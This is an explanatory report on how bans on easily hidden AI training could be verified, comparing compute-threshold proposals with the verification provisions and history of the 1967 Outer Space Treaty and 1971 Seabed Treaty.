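# Verifying Bans on AI Capabilities That Are Easy to Hide, Compared with the Seabed and Outer Space Treaties

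## Verification and bans on things that are easy to hide

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. The term comes mostly from arms control, where the evidence has ranged from satellite photographs of missile fields to inspectors' counts of warheads. The difficulty depends largely on what the agreement forbids. A battleship takes years to build and cannot easily pass for anything else, but a plant that makes nerve agent can look much like one that makes pesticide, so a state would have a fair chance of breaking a ban on nerve agent undetected.

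Some proposed agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would ban things that are easy to hide, such as training a model beyond a certain size, putting a dangerous model into use, or pursuing certain lines of research. This work happens inside buildings, on machines that look the same from the outside whatever they are computing. Governments have signed bans on easily hidden things before. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from two places that were hard to monitor, and gave the parties only limited rights to check compliance. Both treaties are still in force, but whether they are good precedents for AI depends on how much verification helped them last.

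### What verification is for

The most obvious purpose of verification is to detect a violation early enough for the other parties to respond. Verification can also deter violations, because a government may not start a secret programme if it expects others to find it and fears their response. It also helps states that keep the agreement, because rivals who cannot tell that a state is complying will give it little credit and prepare for the worst.

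Much of the argument for verifying AI agreements is based on this need for reassurance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written largely at the research institute RAND, argues that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting itself alone could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that China and the United States could cooperate on more if each were more confident that the other was upholding its commitments.

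It is easier to deter a government from cheating than to reassure others that it isn't cheating. If the penalty is heavy, a modest chance of discovery may be enough to deter it. But finding nothing is reassuring only if the search was likely to find any violation that existed, so an inspector who has checked one building in a hundred can offer little reassurance.

A verifier does not always have to catch the forbidden act. In nuclear non-proliferation, as Baker and colleagues note, other states can presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is hiding something, and an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. This only works if the party had a duty to cooperate. It also creates a difficulty for honest parties, which may have secrets unrelated to the ban, such as a company's models or a navy's equipment, and want to prove compliance without revealing them.

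### Degrees of access

National technical means are the tools a state uses to monitor other states from outside, including satellites, radar and signals interception. A state can use them without the other state's permission, but they are expensive, and a small country may have no effective ones.

An observation right is a treaty right to watch another party's activities without entering or disturbing them. A ship that lowers a camera towards a structure on the seabed is observing it. Inspection means physical access to a site or object, such as opening a door, taking a sample or reading a serial number. A challenge inspection is one that a party can demand because it suspects a violation. Many agreements also have a consultation clause, which lets a party raise a doubt and obliges the other to discuss it.

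These differences matter most when a banned object looks like a permitted one. An observer may watch a sealed container for years and learn its location, size and movements without learning what is inside.

### The treaties of 1967 and 1971

Work towards the Outer Space Treaty began in the United Nations in 1957, months before the first satellite flew, according to *Outer Space*, an overview by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). That year the United States and its allies proposed reserving space for peaceful and scientific purposes. The Soviet Union refused because it was preparing to launch that satellite and test its first intercontinental missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. Interest revived after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty* traces to that crisis a 1963 General Assembly resolution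 urging states to keep nuclear weapons out of space. A treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space followed the same year, and it eased Soviet concerns about a broader agreement, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The two superpowers submitted separate drafts in June 1966 and agreed on a common text within six months. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October. It had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to the UN space office's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (UNOOSA, 2025). Orbit was hard to monitor because radar and telescopes could track a satellite but could not show whether it held a camera or a bomb.

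The Seabed Treaty grew out of a newer worry that advances in ocean technology in the 1960s might lead to nuclear installations on the sea floor, according to NTI's *Seabed Treaty*. In March 1969 President Nixon told the American disarmament delegation to explore a ban that would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start" (quoted in Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*). The United States and the Soviet Union began with rival drafts, which differed on what to forbid and how to check it, and submitted a joint draft to the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva on 7 October 1969. Coastal states there worried about their rights, and smaller states doubted whether they could check on violations. The General Assembly approved the final text on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. The treaty opened for signature on 11 February 1971, entered into force on 18 May 1972 and had 94 parties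 by 2014. The smaller states had reason to doubt they could check on violations, because the ocean is nearly four kilometres deep on average and seawater absorbs light within a few hundred metres and most radio waves within a few metres. Cameras and radar in aircraft or satellites therefore cannot reach the bottom. A searcher had to bring sonar or a camera close to the object, using equipment that few states owned.

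A satellite was fairly easy to find but hard to see into, while on the ocean floor much of the work was finding the object at all. A verifier of AI agreements would face both difficulties because of how people build and run AI models.

### How an AI model is trained and run

A modern AI model is a list of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To run a language model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Running a finished model this way is called inference.

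Training produces or changes the weights, which start out random. A program gives the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then usually train the model further, on chosen examples or on tasks with a score. The result is a computer file that anyone who holds it can copy.

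An ordinary processor would take far too long to do this arithmetic, but AI chips do thousands of operations at once. A data centre houses large numbers of these chips and supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections. A large training run needs fast connections because each chip does a share of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others. "Compute" means both the computing work and the hardware that does it. The same chips can generally do both training and inference, so a photograph of a full machine hall does not show which they are doing.

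A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, and there is a common rule of thumb for it:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

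The hardware needed depends on the chip. The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. A well-run job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, the example would take 10,000 H100s about 104 days. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. Nvidia's older A100 has a little under a third of the H100's speed, so 30,000 A100s come to about 9,500 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough, since chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data.

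Many proposals rest on a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which an agreement forbids or regulates an activity. A threshold gives the verifier something to count, but it does not determine how large the facility must be, because fewer chips can do the same work over a longer time. For example, 1,000 H100s would finish the run above in a little under three years. A threshold also does not guarantee that the rule catches the dangerous models. Baker and colleagues distinguish confirming that a developer trained a model with fewer than some number of operations from showing that staying below that number makes anyone safer.

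### Where an AI violation can hide

A state could break an AI ban in a facility the verifier does not know about. It might put a data centre in a disused factory or under a mountain, or spread its chips over many small sites and link them. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres and finding large scattered collections of chips as part of the same task, because a verifier would have to rule out both. This is similar to the seabed problem, except that a data centre needs a steady supply of electricity and stands on territory the suspected state controls.

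A violation can also take place inside a known facility. Even if the owner has declared a data centre and the verifier knows its address and number of chips, the operator could lie about a job, for instance by handing over a harmless model and claiming it came from a run that produced a different one. Or the operator could describe every declared job truthfully but leave one out, training a forbidden model on machines that are supposedly idle or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues describe a separate check for each case. One confirms that the declared work was what the operator said it was, and the other confirms that the declared work accounts for all the use of the machines. A declared data centre resembles a satellite in that its location is known but its contents are hidden, though a state could agree to let inspectors into a data centre.

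Some forbidden work needs little hardware. Someone who already holds the model in the example above could train it on a further billion tokens for about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is one fifteen-thousandth of the original run and would take 70 H100s roughly a day. For some purposes, that might be enough to change what the model will do. Research can need even less, since a better training method may begin with a page of mathematics and a few small experiments. Baker and colleagues restrict their study to the use of thousands of chips over several months, so as not to intrude on smaller activities. They describe six largely independent layers of checks and think that states could eventually become confident in them, although many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. Even if all six worked, they would not be aimed at a team with a few dozen chips. Neither treaty offers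 much of a parallel, because putting a bomb into orbit requires a rocket.

### Why a ban might hold

A clean record counts in favour of a verification system only so far as some party would have cheated without it. A state may keep a ban because it expects others to detect cheating, or because the forbidden thing is of little use, is too expensive, or does a job that some permitted thing does better. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because in either case nobody reports a violation. Successful cheating leaves the same record, which is a problem for every ban on things that are easy to hide.

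Baker and colleagues suggest that a severe AI scare could bring rival powers together quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did, but that even then states might cooperate only if they could verify one another's compliance. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed both the Outer Space and Seabed treaties, the first within five years of that crisis, without insisting on a strong system of inspection. Perhaps they could learn enough from their own satellites, radars and ships. In that case modest checking can support a ban on something hard to see, and designers of AI agreements have a model to study. Or perhaps they asked for little checking because neither side much wanted what it was giving up. A ban on advanced AI would have no such advantage if, as Baker and colleagues believe, even well-meaning developers are under competitive pressure to neglect the risks. The parties may have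 kept weapons out of orbit and off the ocean floor because they would have been caught, or because they had better places to put them. It is unclear whether either reason would lead a government to keep a ban on AI work that it could do out of sight.

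## What the bans forbid, and which part leaves a trace

A verifier has to look for whatever the rule forbids, so a small difference in wording can change the whole search. The seabed and space treaties targeted the same kinds of weapons, but they forbade different things, so verifiers had different tasks.

### Weapons fixed to the seabed

In Article I of the treaty, reproduced in NTI's *Seabed Treaty Text*, the parties promise not to "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor or in the ground beneath it. The promise also covers launchers and other structures "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons". A state can therefore break the treaty with an empty launcher, so a verifier needs to find only the structure, not a weapon inside it.

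The words "specifically designed" also make violations hard to identify. An oil company's installation with room for a missile is legal unless someone designed it to hold one or puts a weapon in it. Anyone who finds an unfamiliar structure has to work out its purpose from its appearance.

The Seabed Treaty's ban applies in full from 12 miles off the coast. Inside that line, a coastal state may emplace the banned weapons on the seabed. Other states may not, except beneath the coastal state's territorial waters, where the ban does not apply at all. A launcher is therefore lawful 11 miles from its owner's shore but not 13 miles out, though an observer can at least measure the distance. The ban does not cover submarines carrying nuclear missiles, because they are not emplaced on the seabed, nor does it cover conventional weapons or listening devices.

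The listening devices were one reason for the narrow wording. The Soviet draft of March 1969 would have banned every military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles, according to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history on a Federation of American Scientists website. That would have included the submarine-tracking systems fixed to the ocean floor, which the United States considered essential to its defence. The Americans also argued that nobody could verify a ban on all weapons. They thought a ban on nuclear installations would be easier to verify, because any structure able to handle nuclear devices would be large, elaborate and hard to install in secret. They added that a cheat would probably install several weapons, as one or two would not be worth the breach. This argument suited a government that wanted to keep its listening systems, and there was no seabed missile base to test it against,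 but it did tie the ban to something a search might find.

### A warhead inside a satellite

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty (NTI, *Outer Space Treaty Text*) commits the parties not to "place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. It also bans installing such weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. The phrase about objects carrying weapons came from a 1963 UN resolution, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

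Unlike the seabed treaty, the article has no rule on structures in orbit. A satellite with a compartment built for a warhead is legal while the compartment is empty. Any warhead is loaded on the ground before launch, and after that a lawful satellite and an unlawful one differ only in what is inside the casing. The rule for the Moon is stricter and easier to check, because it forbids military bases, fortifications, weapons tests and manoeuvres, most of which a visitor could see.

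The treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to their targets, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* points out. The boundary between orbit and transit is fairly easy to observe, because radar can usually distinguish an orbit from a missile's arc, but it is less clear in law. The Soviet Union developed a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. Cardellini Leipertz (2025), in *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, still calls for clearer guidance on how the treaty applies to transit and partial orbits.

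The warhead itself leaves very little trace. Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, calculated that a small inspecting satellite four kilometres from a warhead would detect an average of five neutrons in about a week. This was for an orbit where natural radiation would knock neutrons out of the warhead's uranium. Inspectors may also have many satellites to check. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, considers a warhead hidden in, or disguised as, one satellite of a large constellation, using the example of the 7,852 Starlink satellites in steady operation in March 2026.

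### What the AI proposals forbid

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. They define superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not test for that ability in a model that does not yet exist, so the researchers wrote the treaty's working rules largely in terms of compute.

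The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and give access to its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site. Further training of models that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. Within 120 days, the parties must move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors monitor how the chips are used. The draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, but people may keep running existing models. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto.

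Two of these provisions make a violation easier to prove. The Seabed Treaty requires someone to judge what a structure is for, whereas the draft treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owner intended. An undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is also a violation in itself, much like an empty launcher on the seabed, so an inspector who finds such a cluster does not have to prove what anyone did with it. The limit also covers chips in different places if fast links connect them or they work together on a job, which makes it harder to evade by splitting up a cluster.

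Other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways of verifying them, four of which give figures. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Two of them also limit the speed of the hardware, which the table converts into a number of H100s, counting each as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

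| Proposal | Training banned above | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

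The highest compute threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. A training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model with 400 billion weights, would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the other two. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the compute used to train models already in use, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that a low limit leaves some margin of safety if better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

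### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The drafters worry about what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit that directly. But nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead, as "an available proxy". *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that regulators can count compute, detect it and deny it to people, and that only a few companies make the chips. The same paper adds that a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as training compute grows, which makes compute a reasonable guide to capability.

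The American argument in 1969 rested on the hope that a nuclear installation on the seabed would be too big to hide. Similarly, the hope now is that training a dangerous AI model takes too many chips to hide. But the American negotiators could also assume that a cheat would want several weapons, whereas one training run may be enough because a finished model is easy to copy.

Training compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. A developer can get more out of a finished model by spending more compute on inference, for example by having it work through a problem at length or try many answers and pick the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold might in this way match one trained above it. This has limits, since an older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. The paper suggests a lower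 threshold for models whose later training prepares them to benefit from heavy inference. The laws now in force have not adopted this. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing compute thresholds, found that all of them depend on training compute and that none creates a duty based on inference.

Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous results need a great deal of inference, they may also need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That would not help with distillation or fine-tuning, which can produce a capable model with less compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the small model can become far more capable than its training compute would suggest. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further, typically with less than 1 per cent of the original compute according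 to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on fine-tuning older models, but this is fairly loose. For a model that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, it would allow further training with nearly 0.3 per cent of that amount.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would define the rule by capability, controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of ability. That is closer to what people fear, but a verifier would have to examine the model itself, which is as hidden from outside as a warhead in a satellite.

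### How few chips can break a limit

How many chips it takes to exceed a limit depends on how long the operator is willing to wait:

days needed = FLOP limit ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real job achieves. If each H100 has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 3 days, 1,000 take about 29 days, and 100 take about 290 days. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in 290 days takes 100,000 H100s.

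The lower the limit, the smaller the facility that can break it. To exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a state would need one of the larger data centres in the world, or many smaller ones working together. To exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need a hundred chips, which fit with their cooling equipment in a 12-metre container, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. They estimate that satellites reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. A high limit is therefore easier to verify, but it permits more powerful models.

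Limits on hardware avoid part of this problem, because inspectors can count chips and a cap on their number slows a cheat down. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an owner could keep 16 H100s undeclared, which would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Miotti's proposal, a cluster at the maximum of 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. The protection is weaker for fine-tuning, since the same 16 undeclared H100s could pass the 10²³ limit on further training in about six months. That would still be illegal, but inspectors would not be monitoring those chips.

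### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

These calculations describe how much compute a run uses, and the amount needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Researchers find better designs for models, better ways to train them and better data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ *r*ᵗ

Estimates of *r* vary widely. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a study published in 2024. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the annual fall at several times and possibly ten times or more. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60. The top figure comes from MIRI's December 2025 analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It traced how the smallest training run needed to reach each of several levels of test performance shrank over time. The weighted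 average was 60, but the weights were subjective, and the median was 16. The analysis measures how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that some model already has, which a covert project might be trying to do, so the higher figures deserve some consideration here.

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, or 100,000 H100s running for 290 days. If the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over six years, and 100 H100s could supply that in the same 290 days. If it fell by a factor of ten each year, it would reach that level in three years, and by a factor of sixty, in about 20 months.

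A fixed threshold would become less effective as AI progress continued. Developers in monitored data centres could lawfully train steadily more capable models below it. Elsewhere, as Barnett points out, clusters once too small to matter would become large enough to train dangerous models, and in the extreme case a single consumer graphics chip would be enough. Inspectors would therefore have to search for more hardware with each year of progress.

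Small projects may gain less than these rates suggest, because some improvements depend on scale. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an algorithm might double efficiency in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiply it a thousandfold in a run of 10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes of this kind: the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training text. Scale dependence would limit what a team with a handful of chips could achieve, but it would limit a run of 10²⁴ FLOP less, because that is much nearer the large end of Forethought's example.

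The evidence that progress depends on ever larger runs is mixed at best, so a ban on large runs may not slow the drift. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models and estimated the compute used to develop each. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed half of them. A compute limit alone would therefore probably leave much of the progress in place. Scher and colleagues add a ban on research for this reason, although research leaves far less for an outsider to see than a data centre does. They also worry about sudden jumps, since by one estimate the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

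The drafters of the 1967 and 1971 treaties did not have this problem. The 12-mile limit and the meaning of "nuclear weapon" stayed the same, so slow procedures were workable. An amendment to either treaty binds only the states that accept it, and the Seabed Treaty scheduled its first review for five years after it entered into force. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 in that time. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the agreement's technical body change a threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

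Lowering the threshold would bring dangerous models back under the ban, but each tenfold cut would also let a violator exceed the threshold in the same time with a tenth as many chips. If the limit on new training fell to 10²³ FLOP, ten H100s could exceed it in about 290 days, and the draft lets an owner keep 16 undeclared.

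## The right to observe on the seabed

The Seabed Treaty lets every party look for violations but does not assign anyone to do so. Under Article III(1), as reproduced by NTI, each party has the right "to verify through observations the activities of other States Parties" on the ocean floor beyond the 12-mile zone. The only condition is that the observation must not interfere with those activities.

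### What an observer may do

If a navy suspects a structure 50 miles off another party's coast, it may send a ship, lower a sonar or a camera, and stay as long as it likes. The article does not require it to get permission, give notice, or even have grounds for suspicion. The ship could probably have sailed there anyway, because the high seas are open to all. But the other party has accepted in advance that foreigners will watch, so it cannot easily call the visit a hostile act. If the observation leaves a reasonable doubt, the two governments must consult.

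The right to observe does not include a right to enter seabed installations. When the United States and the Soviet Union presented their joint draft in October 1969, the American delegate, James Leonard, told the Geneva disarmament conference that the draft implied no right of access to installations and no duty to disclose lawful activities. The final text mentions inspection, but if an installation's owner has come forward, the owner must agree to it.

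A party does not have to declare what it has built on the seabed, so an observer has no list to check a discovery against. An undeclared structure there may be legal, unlike an undeclared cluster of chips under the draft by Scher and colleagues. There is also no inspectorate, so a search takes place only if a government chooses to pay for it.

The right to observe begins at the outer edge of the zone, 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) offshore. In 1971, some states claimed territorial waters only three miles wide. Between 3 and 12 miles from their coasts, the treaty forbade other states to emplace nuclear weapons, but Article III(1) gave no state the right to look for them.

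The right to observe depends on anyone being free to enter the waters above the deep seabed. A data centre stands on a state's own territory, where foreigners have no such freedom. A similar clause in an AI agreement would therefore let them do little more than they can already do with satellites.

### Structures without a known owner

A launcher on the ocean floor may have no markings to show which state put it there. Article III(3) sets out a separate procedure for such cases. A party that has doubts about the structure must notify the other parties in the region and ask them, and any other party, whether it is theirs. If the inquiries identify the owner, that state must consult and cooperate. If they do not, the inquiring party may inspect the object after inviting the parties in the region and any other party that wants to take part.

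An observer therefore has stronger rights over a structure that nobody claims than over one with a known owner. A government asked about a launcher it had secretly installed could admit ownership and face questions, or deny it and give up the right to refuse an inspection. It could also remove the launcher while the inquiries were going on, and the article sets no deadline for answering them.

Article III(5) covers parties that lack the equipment to observe the seabed themselves. A party may verify by its own means, with the help of another party, or through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations. The treaty does not create any such procedures or oblige any party to lend equipment. In 1971, a small state that suspected one superpower of a violation would in practice have had to ask the other for help and trust what it reported.

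### How the clause came about

Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, brought the subject to the United Nations in August 1967, when he proposed reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes. By 1969 the superpowers had taken opposite sides on how to check a ban. Although the Soviet Union generally resisted foreign inspectors, it wanted to open every seabed installation beyond 12 miles to the other parties, provided they opened theirs in return. It modeled this proposal on the Outer Space Treaty's rule for the Moon, according to the history by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

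The United States rejected this. Its own draft of May 1969 banned only weapons of mass destruction, but applied the ban from 3 miles offshore. The Americans argued that a rule suited to the Moon would not suit the seabed, because no state had jurisdiction over any part of the Moon, while many claimed parts of the seabed and were already working there. They also did not want Soviet visitors to examine their submarine-tracking systems, which a right of entry would have allowed. They considered entry unnecessary because they expected any nuclear installation to be easy to see from outside.

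The joint draft followed the American approach. It gave parties a "right to verify" without interfering, allowed them to seek help from other parties, and committed them to consult. The Soviet delegate said this would ensure effective verification, but other governments were less sure. At the next meeting the Canadian delegate, George Ignatieff, asked how a state was to exercise the right, and proposed a procedure in a working paper. The procedure was meant to detect any significant breach quickly and eventually produce incontrovertible evidence of it, while protecting the rights of coastal states. The negotiators revised the joint draft three times, and the final treaty met some of Canada's requests.

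| Canada's proposal, October 1969 | Final treaty |
|---|---|
| A sequence of steps from observation to the Security Council | Included |
| Access to a suspect installation as a last resort | Only if the owner agrees, or if nobody can identify the owner |
| Help for less equipped states through the UN Secretary-General | Help from another party, or through UN procedures that the treaty does not specify |
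| Advance notice to a coastal state before verification on its continental shelf | No advance notice, but a coastal state may join any consultation that follows |
| Review conferences | One after five years, and others if a majority there wants them |

Coastal states were worried about the continental shelf, the shallower seabed that extends from the land. A 1958 convention had given them the right to explore it and exploit its resources, and much of it lies beyond 12 miles. A foreign ship could examine a state's oil equipment there on the pretext of verification. Italy's delegate, Mr Caracciolo, said that states with very long coastlines feared unjustified verification operations. Some governments claimed authority as far as 200 miles out, and to them a treaty that began at 12 miles looked like a decision against their claim. The final text was meant to reassure both groups. Observers must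 show "due regard" for rights over the shelf, and under Article IV nothing in the treaty affects any state's position on the law of the sea. El Salvador and Peru still cast the only two votes against the treaty in the General Assembly, and Ecuador and France abstained.

States without deep-sea technology had a different complaint, that in practice only the superpowers could use a right that all parties held equally. Some delegations proposed a special body to watch the seabed, and others wanted to give the task to an existing international organisation. The United States and the Soviet Union opposed both ideas, arguing that a new body was unnecessary, premature and costly. Japan's delegate, Mr Nakayama, concluded that, with the technology of the time, states would have to be content with observation and consultation, and hoped that the parties would revisit the procedure as technology improved.

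### The review conferences

Article VII of the Seabed Treaty required the first review conference to take "any relevant technological developments" into account. According to FAS, the conference met in Geneva from 20 June to 1 July 1977 and concluded that the treaty's first five years had demonstrated its effectiveness. The second conference, in September 1983, called the treaty an important and effective measure, and the third, in September 1989, confirmed these findings.

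The delegates had little evidence for such a verdict. In 1977 the Dutch delegate complained that the conference had received no information about new technology. He found it hard to believe that there was nothing to report, because that would mean nobody was doing anything military on the seabed. The Romanian delegate pointed out that the treaty did not specify how states would learn of advances in ocean research. Japan submitted a working paper on the verification procedures (listed among the conference documents by UNODA), but the parties did not change Article III.

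The same dispute arose again in 1983. The three depositary governments (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which keep the treaty's official records) told the conference that no technological development had affected the treaty. Several delegations disputed this. Sweden's delegate described how a state might build a caisson, a large watertight chamber, inside its territorial waters and put missiles in it. In a crisis, the state could tow the chamber out and lower it to the seabed. Until then it would have broken no rule, and other parties would have had no right to observe the chamber. The conference asked the UN Secretary-General to collect information on new technology, but only from officially available sources, which were unlikely to include anything a government wanted to hide.

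The 1989 conference agreed that the next one would meet no earlier than 1996, but that meeting has never taken place. According to FAS's *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, decided in 1992 that further reviews were unnecessary. UNODA's list of review documents ends in 1989. Under the treaty, a majority of the parties at each conference decides when to hold the next, so once the meetings lapsed there was no automatic date for another.

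There is no public record of any party formally invoking Article III against another. A serious use of the procedure should have left one, because a party that still has doubts after consultation must notify all the others, and must circulate a report after any further checks. But a survey by a navy submarine or a private conversation between two embassies would leave no public record. The lack of a record therefore does not show whether parties have searched often and found nothing or have hardly searched at all. The three favourable verdicts do not settle this either, since none of the conferences had a survey of the seabed to work from.

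Searching the seabed has become easier since the last review. By the mid-1980s a ship could map a strip of ocean floor several kilometres wide with sonar, and could tow instruments close to the bottom for a sharper picture. *Seabed War* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that Russia could now build a fairly cheap unmanned vehicle that carries explosives to depths of 1,000 to 2,500 metres, and launch it from a small civilian vessel. A similar vehicle could carry a camera, so a state without a deep-sea navy has a better chance of using Article III(1) than it had in 1971.

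But the law has moved in favour of the states being watched. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, gave coastal states the exclusive right to authorise and regulate structures on the continental shelf, which can extend 350 miles from the coast or further. The right to observe still applies there, but a coastal state is now more likely to see a foreign survey ship near its installations as an intruder.

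### The reports about Skif

A case resembling the Swedish warning emerged on 21 May 2026, when the German public broadcasters WDR and NDR reported that Russia had probably been working for years on placing nuclear missiles on the seabed. Their journalists had spent months studying satellite images, Russian scientific databases and historical documents, and interviewing military personnel and experts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* (2026). The project and its missile are named after the Scythians, an ancient nomadic people (*Skythen* in German, *Skif* in Russian).

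The best documented part of the story is the *Zvezdochka*, a 96-metre ship that operates from Severodvinsk, a shipbuilding city on the White Sea. It has cranes and ramps for handling heavy equipment at sea, even in icy waters. According to The Maritime Executive's *Russia May Have Revived the Idea of a Seabed Ballistic Missile Launcher* (2026), it belongs to the Main Directorate for Deep-Sea Research, a secretive branch of the Russian defence ministry known as GUGI. In 2017 Viktor Bondarev, who had commanded Russia's Aerospace Forces, told a Russian news agency that Skif missiles hidden on the seabed were part of the country's arsenal.

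Most of the other details come from unnamed NATO and intelligence sources. They believe that the project began in the late 1990s and that its missile is a modified Sineva, which Russian submarines already carry, and has a range of several thousand kilometres. Crews would lower it in a silo or container to a depth of several hundred metres, where it could stay for a long time before being launched remotely. The sources think that the *Zvezdochka* places the missiles, possibly with help from a special submarine, the *Sarov*, and that the first tests took place several years ago.

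Nobody has publicly shown that a missile is on the seabed now. Fakti's *The secret Russian project Scythia* (2026), a detailed account of the investigation from a Bulgarian news site, says it is uncertain whether the project has got beyond the design phase. That is hard to reconcile with Bondarev's remark unless he was exaggerating, which would suit a weapon meant partly to intimidate. NATO and the Russian defence ministry declined to comment. The Russian embassy in Berlin said it had no information on the matter, according to the Deutsche Welle report carried in bb.lv's *NATO Suspects Russia May Be Placing Nuclear Missiles on the Ocean Floor* (2026).

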